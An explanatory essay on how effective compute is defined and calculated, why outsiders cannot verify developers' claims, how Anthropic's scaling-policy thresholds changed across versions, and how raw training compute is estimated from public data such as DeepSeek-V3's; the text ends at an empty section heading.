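# Why outside parties cannot check a developer's effective compute claims

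## What an effective compute claim says

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, counting better methods as extra computing power. If a developer says a new model has six times the effective compute of an older one, it means that matching the new model with the older training methods would have taken six times the computation used to train the older model. Training the new model may have taken much less computation than that.

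Effective compute exists as a measure because a plain count of operations misses improvements in algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that companies can also use effective compute to choose the checkpoints for their safety policies, so an error in the figure can affect how those policies are applied.

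### Compute, loss and the training recipe

A language model contains a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Raw compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler estimate that one Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

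Training compute, C, can also be estimated with the shortcut C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes this formula from earlier work. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, or a little over sixty weeks on that one chip.

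Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 per cent on the right token, and a loss of 1.93 to about 14.5 per cent. The developer measures loss on a body of text called the evaluation set. Some developers and researchers instead use a benchmark score on a set of tasks.

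Two runs with the same raw compute can end at quite different losses, depending on how the developer uses it. The training recipe is everything besides the quantity of compute that determines the result: architecture, data, optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), settings and code. Researchers differ on what they include in the recipe. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, include architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and the split between parameters and data, but ran no experiments on datasets.

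In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested datasets as well as model recipes. They took a public model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. A definition of "recipe" that leaves out data would miss most of that gain, at least in models this small.

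To compare methods across time, a developer holds one older recipe fixed, called the reference recipe. The developer measures a scale-up such as "4x" from a particular earlier model, called the reference model. The comparison usually concerns pretraining, the long main run on bulk text, because existing scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute. Post-training, which follows that run and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, fits the scheme less easily.

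### From a loss to an amount of compute

If someone trains a series of models with one recipe and gives each more compute than the last, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, and the scaling runs are the smaller training runs to which researchers fit it. Ho and colleagues start from a version with two penalties, one for having too few parameters and another for having too little data. When the developer always splits the compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the penalties shrink together and a single term can replace them:

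L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L(C) is the loss that the recipe reaches with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It is above zero because no model can predict every next word of a text. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible loss. The constant A sets how large it is at the start of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. With a = 0.15, each doubling of compute removes only about 10 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly a hundred times as much compute.

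Effective compute comes from reading the reference recipe's curve backwards. Put the new model's loss, L_new, on the left-hand side and solve for the compute:

C_eff = (A / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

The efficiency multiplier is the effective compute divided by the raw compute that the new model used, C_eff / C_new. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute, which is the same relation rearranged.

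An invented example makes the sizes concrete. The reference model used an amount of compute C0 and has a loss of 2.00. The reference recipe's curve has E = 1.70 and a = 0.15, so the reducible loss at C0 is 0.30. The new model used 3 × C0 and has a loss of 1.93, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.23. Because the reference model lies on the curve, A drops out and only the ratio of the two gaps remains:

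C_eff = (0.30 / 0.23)^(1/0.15) × C0 ≈ 5.9 × C0

The developer could therefore announce "5.9 times the effective compute of the reference model". The efficiency multiplier is 5.9 / 3, or about 2.0, which means each operation in the new run achieved as much as about two in the old one.

That factor of two comes from a difference in loss of roughly 0.02. On the same curve, the old recipe with 3 × C0 would have reached a loss of about 1.95, and the new recipe reached 1.93. The exponent 1/a magnifies this difference into the multiplier. The example's value of a is plausible but on the high side. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 in their own experiments and list earlier results from 0.092 to 0.154. A smaller a would turn the same drop in loss into a larger multiple.

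The formula also gives extreme or undefined values near the irreducible loss. If the new model had reached a loss of 1.75, its effective compute would be about 150,000 × C0. At a loss of 1.70 or below, its effective compute would be undefined, because on this curve the old recipe could not reach that loss with any amount of compute.

### The run that nobody carried out

The developer trained the old recipe with C0, and perhaps with several smaller amounts of compute, then drew a curve through the results and extended it to 5.9 × C0. An effective compute figure is therefore a statement about what would have happened in a training run that nobody carried out.

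Quantities like effective compute came into use through work such as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), from OpenAI. The paper measured an observable quantity, the training compute that successive architectures needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was AlexNet's 79.1 per cent accuracy on a standard image test, where an answer counted if the right label was among the model's top five. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44.

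Both sides of that comparison were real training runs, but the factor still depended partly on when training stopped. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its training had ended there, the factor would have been 30.

Later in the same paper, Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute of the largest training runs by an efficiency gain of 25 and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" compute. They asked the reader to imagine the 2012 models "scaled up" with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the result. They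 described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. For runs too expensive to carry out, they proposed extrapolating scaling laws, as in the example above.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this comparison the compute-equivalent gain and described how to calculate it. They wanted one unit for gains on very different tests from improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They measure how well a model with training compute C performs with and without the enhancement. They then estimate, rather than measure, the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the better result. The gain is C′/C. If the new recipe takes the place of the enhancement in the running example, C is 3 × C0, C′ is 5.9 × C0, and the gain is the efficiency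 multiplier of 2.0.

It is easier to make the comparison in the other direction, by training the new recipe with less and less compute until it only just matches the old model's loss of 2.00, and seeing how much compute that saved. Such runs take little compute, and the factor of 44 comes from this kind of comparison. Davidson and colleagues call this definition equally valid, but warn that the two definitions give different values if the gain changes with scale.

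The compute that a new recipe saves can change a great deal with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older architecture, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Savings measured on a small run therefore do not establish how much compute the new recipe would save on a large one.

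The direct test would be to carry out the missing run. By definition, this would require the new model's compute times the efficiency multiplier. In the example, the developer would use about twice the new model's compute, with a method it had already replaced, to get a model no better than the one it has. Patel and Han retrained old recipes, but their largest compute budget was 10^19 FLOP, and even at that scale they had to extrapolate some of their multipliers. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, a million times that budget.

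### Withheld evidence and missing evidence

The running example depends on six pieces of evidence, and they are not all out of reach for the same reason.

| Evidence | Value in the example | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute of the reference model | C0 | In the developer's records |
| Loss of the reference model | 2.00 | In the developer's records |
| Constants of the reference curve | E = 1.70, a = 0.15 | The developer's estimates from its scaling runs |
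| Raw compute of the new model | 3 × C0 | In the developer's records; outsiders can sometimes estimate it |
| Loss of the new model | 1.93 | In the developer's records |
| Loss of the reference recipe at 5.9 × C0 | 1.93, by extrapolation | No such run exists |

Most of the table describes an access problem, in which the records exist but the developer keeps them private. An outsider, meaning someone with only public information and ordinary access to the product, does not see them. An auditor, meaning an independent party to whom the developer opens its private records or systems, could see them. The last row describes an estimation problem, which access does not solve. Even an auditor with every file in the company would find only an extrapolation, because the developer has nothing better.

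The estimation problem gets worse the further the curve is extrapolated. In the example, the curve has to extend from C0 to 5.9 × C0, less than one order of magnitude beyond an existing model. That is a short distance by the field's standards. Epoch AI complains that the work on transformers and LSTMs involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". A developer's estimate is more reliable when it counts from a recent reference model than from a very old one. An auditor could judge the difference, but an outsider usually cannot tell how far the scaling runs went.

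Heim and Koessler, who wrote about which measures regulators should rely on, discuss effective compute under the heading "Difficult to verify externally". They write that verifying it may require more proprietary information than checking raw compute, and that publishing it beside the raw compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals. External bodies also lack a standard method. Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute is currently best suited to internal company use, and they recommend against using it for regulation. Yet in their table of possible measures, they rate its external verifiability "medium", compared with "high" for training compute.

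The table removes much of the tension. Heim and Koessler call it a first-pass ranking, and "medium" is the lowest rating they give any of its eleven measures for external verifiability. Loss and capability evaluations are also rated "medium". Training compute is rated "high" partly because third parties, such as companies that rent out computing power, can confirm how much a customer used without revealing how the customer used it. No supplier holds a comparable record of effective compute. The "medium" rating is defensible for an auditor, who can recompute the figure from the developer's files and judge the extrapolation, but it is generous for an outsider.

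"Cannot check" here means that no outsider can confirm the figure, though some claims still have bounds. When Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain exactly, they often settled for a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken an estimated 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain above 20. Even that limit is unreliable, because the two models differ in more than their use of tools.

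In the running example, an outsider who estimated the new model's raw compute at 3 × C0 could infer that its effective compute is at least 3 × C0, provided the new recipe is at least as good as the old one. A claim of "2x" would then need an explanation, which might be innocent. Developers train many models on far more data than their size warrants, which makes training less efficient, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Raw compute alone would give the outsider no reason to find a claim of 5.9 × C0 more or less credible than one of 4 × C0 or 8 × C0.

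## Establish exactly what the developer has claimed

A multiple such as "4x" can mean several things, and each meaning leads to a different calculation. Anyone checking the claim first has to work out from its wording what the developer counted, what baseline it used, and what measure it applied.

### Six items a claim has to state

To repeat the calculation in the running example, an auditor would need the developer to state six things:

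- The reference recipe, with a version or a date. Suppose the developer had adopted an intermediate recipe, 1.5 times as efficient as the old one, before it trained the new model. Against that recipe, the new model's efficiency multiplier is about 1.3 instead of 2.0.
- The reference model, and the rule for replacing it. Two successive models that each gain 3x make 9x together. If the developer counts each model from the one before, neither reaches 4x.
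- The performance measure, meaning the loss or score and the data or tasks behind it.
- The range of compute, from the smallest scaling run to the largest, and the distance by which the developer extended the curve beyond them.
- The training stages counted, which may be pretraining alone or pretraining and post-training together.
- The uncertainty. In the running example, an error of 0.005 in the new model's loss puts the result anywhere between 5.1x and 6.8x.

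A developer could state its reference model and the training stages in a sentence each while revealing very little. Test data and scaling runs are more sensitive, but even a rough description of them would rule out some interpretations of the number.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put effective compute into its safety policy in 2023 and has changed the wording several times since. Some versions added details that later ones removed.

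### The first 4x rule

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter security and deployment measures than the one below. It promised to test its models for the dangerous capabilities of the next level after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

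Anthropic paired the 4x interval with a safety buffer because models grow in large steps and thorough testing takes time, so a model could pass a dangerous level before anyone noticed. It aimed to build tests that would give a warning 6x before the level of real concern. A model that stayed just below the warning at one test could grow by at most 4x before the next, which would leave it a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, short of the level of concern.

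That margin leaves little room for error in the effective compute figure. If Anthropic measured a jump as 4x when it was really 6x, the buffer would be gone. On the curve in the running example, a 4x gain lowers the loss from 2.00 to about 1.944 and a 6x gain lowers it to about 1.929, so the two losses differ by less than 0.015.

Anthropic loosely defined effective compute as the compute that a model's training would have required without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company would measure it by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example through the loss on a test set. The definition doesn't include a date after which improvements are excluded, so the baseline could be the training recipe for Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, or an older one. It also doesn't specify a test set, and "for example" allows for measures other than loss.

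The suggested measure also fits the definition poorly. Since the reference recipe excludes better fine-tuning, any gain from fine-tuning should count towards the new model's effective compute. But fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and the loss on ordinary text may barely reflect this. The three-month tests covered this gap because they ran on a fixed schedule, regardless of measured effective compute.

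Effective compute is also harder to measure during a training run because, as Anthropic acknowledged, performance may not scale linearly with compute partway through. A mid-run figure of 4x would require a rule for comparing an unfinished model with finished ones, and the evaluation protocol in version 1.0 has none.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, and the review is still on the web page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to the policy. The company admitted four shortfalls. For example, it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the added risk to be minimal.

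None of the four shortfalls concerns the 4x interval. Anthropic may have always kept to it, or the three-month deadline may always have come first. An outsider could not tell which, because the policy did not require Anthropic to publish each model's effective compute.

### The 4x rule in version 2.2

Version 2.0, from October 2024, lengthened the calendar interval to six months and kept the 4x interval. It dropped the 6x buffer, which had been the reason for the 4x interval's size, because Anthropic no longer thought anyone could predict the right buffer precisely. The new version instead used informal forecasts of how further training and better techniques would change the test results.

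Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the fullest definition of effective compute in the series. A K-fold increase means that a pretrained model improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have if the developer had trained the baseline model with K times the compute. The policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least 4x the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, asked for it. Anthropic could therefore skip a comprehensive assessment if it estimated an increase of 3.9x instead of 4.1x.

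This version specifies the reference model and the training stages covered. Effective compute is measured against the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, so two successive 3x increases multiply to 9x and trigger a new assessment. The measure covers pretraining. Anthropic measured later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

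The reference recipe is less clear. It is presumably the baseline model's own recipe, but a recipe has to change somewhat when it is scaled up. Anthropic gave no rule for dividing the extra compute between parameters and data, or for deciding whether to retune the settings.

The policy describes the performance measure in three ways. The main text refers to automated tests in risk-relevant domains, while a footnote refers to relevant tasks and then to a planned weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. Anthropic published neither the datasets nor the weights, and the choice of either could move a borderline model across the 4x line. It called the method "an open research question" and reserved the right to replace the metric with another "in a similar spirit". If Anthropic reported in two successive years that a model was below 4x, outsiders could not assume that it had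 measured the same thing both times.

Anthropic also used a 1x threshold. If a model needed the security of the third safety level and Anthropic had not yet put it in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. A 1x claim is far easier to check than a 4x claim because the comparison model exists, so an auditor could test both models on the same data and see which did better. Checking a 4x claim also requires estimating how well a larger run of the old recipe would have done.

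### From 35x a year to a threshold of 1,000x

Version 2.2 also contains a much larger multiple, in its AI R&D-5 capability threshold, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. Anthropic would treat the threshold as reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model was observed or projected to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

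To turn this into a number, Anthropic multiplied three yearly growth factors:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The 4.2 is the growth in raw compute used to train frontier models. The 2.8 is the gain from more efficient algorithms. For both, Anthropic pointed to published estimates from Epoch AI, and the second goes back to the work of Ho and colleagues. The 3 stands for post-training enhancements, and its only stated basis is an "informal estimate". Growth compounds from year to year, so two years at this pace give:

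35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000x.

Squaring the yearly rate also squares any error in it. If post-training contributed 2x a year instead of 3x, the yearly rate would be about 24x and the threshold about 550x. If it contributed 4x, they would be about 47x and 2,200x. The threshold is just as sensitive to algorithmic gains, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at roughly two to six times a year. That range would give thresholds from about 640x to 5,700x. The rounding from 1,225 to 1,000 is small compared with these differences.

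The multiplication also assumes that each factor stays the same when the others change. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives reason to doubt this, because the saving they found depended heavily on the amount of compute.

The policy uses nearly the same name for both measures, but the 4x trigger covers only pretraining, while the 35x also includes a factor of three for post-training. Without that factor, the yearly rate is 11.8x, or about 140x over two years. Anyone who compared a pretraining figure from the first rule with the 1,000x in the second would therefore be using a threshold about seven times too high.

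At 11.8x a year, a developer needs almost seven months to gain 4x. If Anthropic kept to the average pace, the six-month limit would usually have come before the 4x trigger, though a large new model could have passed 4x earlier.

This threshold refers to "the world's most capable model," which another company may have trained. If so, Anthropic has no access to the training records and has to estimate the model's effective compute, so it may be missing the same evidence as other outside parties.

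### The end of the 4x rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the 4x trigger in February 2026 and mentions it only in the changelog entry for version 2.0. Anthropic now promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and a published discussion whenever it released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. It attached no multiple to that phrase. A dispute over whether a model reached 4x can therefore only concern earlier versions of the policy.

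Anthropic kept an acceleration threshold but removed the 35x and 1,000x figures. Under the new wording, the threshold applied once the company determined that a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The wording does not make clear whether the old figures still apply.

Readers soon pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" was ambiguous. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that the phrase could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specifies the first meaning. The two meanings can differ greatly, because twice the research effort may yield much less than twice the progress if, for example, experiments have to wait for computing power.

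### From 9x to 81x

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, gives a fuller version of the threshold. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, regardless of the rate of progress. The other way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which capabilities advance, and it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering rather than from more staff or compute.

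Anthropic explained the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient, which makes a 9x "effective scaleup". Double the rate means achieving two normal years of progress in one:

(3 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 81

The result is 81x and not 18x because each year multiplies what the previous one achieved.

The example has a much lower baseline than the 35x of version 2.2, and it has no separate factor for post-training. At 35x a year, a gain of 81x takes a little over 1.2 years. A developer that gained 81x in one year would therefore exactly meet the condition in the new example, but would be only about a quarter ahead of the normal pace by the old calculation. Anthropic offered the 81x as an illustration ("something like"), so it would be wrong to quote it as the threshold, although the policy gives no other number.

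The baseline has become harder for outside parties to estimate. In version 2.2 it was the average rate of progress for 2018 to 2024, which others could at least try to estimate. In version 3.4, Anthropic compares progress both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Anthropic does not name the generations or give either rate.

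Anthropic explained one difficult case in the changelog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress would have slowed from 9x to 3x a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9x. The tools would have doubled the rate, since one year at 9x achieves as much as two years at 3x. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall pace had not risen and might just continue. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

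The two conditions require different evidence. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could examine whether progress had doubled, given an agreed measure and baseline. The share due to automation depends on how fast the company would have progressed in the same year with the same staff and chips but without its AI tools, and no one, including Anthropic, has a record of that.

### Claims of acceleration in late 2026

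Developers publish a technical document called a system card with a new model. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, contained an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up. This is a lower bound, so it does not rule out a doubling. The figure can be compared with the threshold only if it measures progress in capabilities rather than researchers' productivity.

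METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a higher figure in November. Anthropic had given METR's researchers access to internal data, but they noted in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to thezvi's summary, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. With some hesitation, they attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

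This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index needs no reference recipe or hypothetical training run, so it avoids the main weakness of effective compute. The result still depends on the baseline period and the models included. thezvi reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9x. Someone with only the released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

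A speed-up interval of 1.3x to 3x corresponds to growth in effective compute of about 17x to 729x a year. This assumes that the index rises by equal steps for equal multiples of effective compute, and that a normal year brings 9x, as in Anthropic's example. The example threshold of 81x lies well inside that range. A developer that reports a speed-up without its interval leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

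Anthropic then made statements on consecutive days that appeared to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, the company amended the prospectus for its stock market listing and declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

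Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 of the policy allows for this by counting an expected doubling as much as an observed one. An expected doubling is much harder to check, though, because an auditor can test Mythos 5.2 but can only judge the reasoning behind a forecast about models Anthropic hasn't built yet.

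Even people with good access have read the threshold differently. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, compared the later assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

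In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and its position against the policy. For outsiders to check it, the analysis would have to include the baseline period, the models covered and the range of uncertainty, and separate what Anthropic has measured from what it expects.

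The table below compares the policy texts with the six items. A policy sets a rule in advance, so a developer would normally report the range of compute and the uncertainty later, with a result. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability assessments without sensitive details, but it did not promise to include the range or the uncertainty.

| Claim or rule | What Anthropic specified | What it left unstated |
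|---|---|---|
| Test after every 4x (Anthropic, version 1.0) | Loss on a test set as one possible measure; better fine-tuning counts | Date of the reference recipe; reference model; test set; range of compute; uncertainty |
| Comprehensive assessment at 4x (Anthropic, version 2.2) | Last comprehensively assessed model as the reference; pretraining only; a planned mix of datasets | How the baseline recipe would scale; datasets and weights; range of compute; uncertainty |
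| About 1,000x in a year (Anthropic, version 2.2) | Average progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline; three growth factors, including post-training | Reference recipe; performance measure; range of compute; uncertainty; basis for the factor of 3 |
| Two years of progress in one (Anthropic, version 3.0) | Progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline | Any multiple; reference recipe and model; performance measure; training stages; range of compute; uncertainty |
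| Double the rate of progress (Anthropic, version 3.4) | Aggregate capabilities; a past rate over at least three model generations; an example of 9x and 81x | The actual baseline rate; reference recipe and models; how to measure aggregate capabilities; training stages; range of compute; uncertainty |

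## Work out what public evidence allows

Raw compute is the part of an effective compute claim that outsiders can sometimes estimate well. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to get the inputs and then to work out the efficiency multiplier from raw compute.

### Two ways to count the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission called *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

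C = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish, so language model training typically reaches 20 to 60 per cent of peak. The peak depends on the number format, and is usually about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

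The parameter method is the shortcut C ≈ 6ND, with one refinement:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two passes through the model. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Only active parameters count. This matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token.

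### The two methods applied to DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model for an outsider to try both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, gives a training speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 38.9 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which puts the peak at about 989 trillion. At peak speed, 2.788 million chip-hours would yield 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods therefore agree if utilization was about 33 per cent, a normal value.

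Zhao and colleagues published a somewhat higher utilization. Applied to the pretraining hours, it gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12 per cent more than the shortcut. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which the factor of six leaves out. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, while 6 × 37 billion is 222 billion.

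This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The speed of 385 trillion operations per second is the number of tokens processed per second multiplied by 250 billion operations per token. The published utilization therefore depends on a count based on the architecture, and a mistake in that count would affect both methods.

An outsider can instead compare the chip-hours with the training speed. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would process 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days, using 2.67 million chip-hours, which is almost exactly the 2.664 million that DeepSeek reported. But 2.664 million is also exactly 14.8 times 180,000, DeepSeek's rounded number of chip-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total instead of adding it up from its logs. An outsider can confirm that these figures are consistent,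 but they all come from DeepSeek.

### How large the error usually is

The two methods give similar estimates when information is complete. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released openly, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

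The error grows when an outsider has only one method. Someone who knew DeepSeek's chip-hours but not its architecture would have to allow for any utilization from 20 to 60 per cent, so the estimate would run from 2.0 to 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The number format could add another factor of two, because DeepSeek did part of its training with 8-bit numbers, and anyone who applied the one-third utilization to the 8-bit peak would get twice the right answer.

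For closed models, an outsider often has to guess nearly everything. Suppose a developer is known to have trained a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. With utilization again between 20 and 60 per cent, the total is between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the developer used the whole cluster for that one model.

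Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods and compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could say only that the largest training runs had "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP. Comparing two closed models combines the errors in both estimates. If each estimate may be off by a factor of two, the true ratio behind an apparent 1.2x increase could be anywhere from 0.3x to 4.8x.

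### What a cloud provider could confirm

Developers often rent their chips, so a cloud provider may have records of a training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It suggests that providers could probably develop ways to use this information to tell large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute the training took.

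That would help with the hardware method, which depends mostly on chip numbers and hours. It would help less with the parameter method, since developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. A provider also cannot currently verify which training data a customer used without direct access to the customer's code and data.

The provider may also not be an independent source, because some leading developers run their own data centers and others have exclusive partnerships with companies that do. Even so, its records would be harder to invent than a single number in a press release.

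### Compute that a raw count leaves out

Even an exact count of a training run's compute may not include all the compute that went into the model. Epoch AI describes several kinds of omitted compute in a newsletter article written with authors from Google DeepMind.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. Training DistilBERT this way required training BERT first, but an outsider who counted only the student's training would leave out that compute, and the method would look about 33 times as efficient.

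Developers also use existing models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, and much of this computation therefore ran on hardware that phi-4's developers did not control.

Reinforcement learning adds more compute. In this stage, the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, often using a separate reward model. A count of the main model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train and run the reward model.

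Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to count all operations equally. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition test during reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

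A published total may leave out much of the compute that contributed to a model, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's official training and says this excludes earlier research and experiments. It lists only 5,000 of those hours, less than 0.2 per cent, as post-training, yet in that stage it transferred reasoning skills from a model in its R1 series. The total presumably excludes R1's training as well.

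The omissions matter most for the efficiency multiplier. In the running example, suppose the developer also used 3 × C0 of compute on a teacher model that served no other purpose. The effective compute stays at 5.9 × C0, because it depends on the new model's loss. But including the teacher doubles the raw compute to 6 × C0 and lowers the multiplier from 2.0 to about 1.0, so the new recipe saved no compute overall.

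There is no agreed rule for what to include in a model's compute total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations an already trained teacher model performs during the student's training, but not the teacher's own training. For a model assembled from several others, they suggest counting only the largest component. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. A developer and an outsider could disagree about raw compute even if both have accurate records.

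### The same compute with a different multiplier

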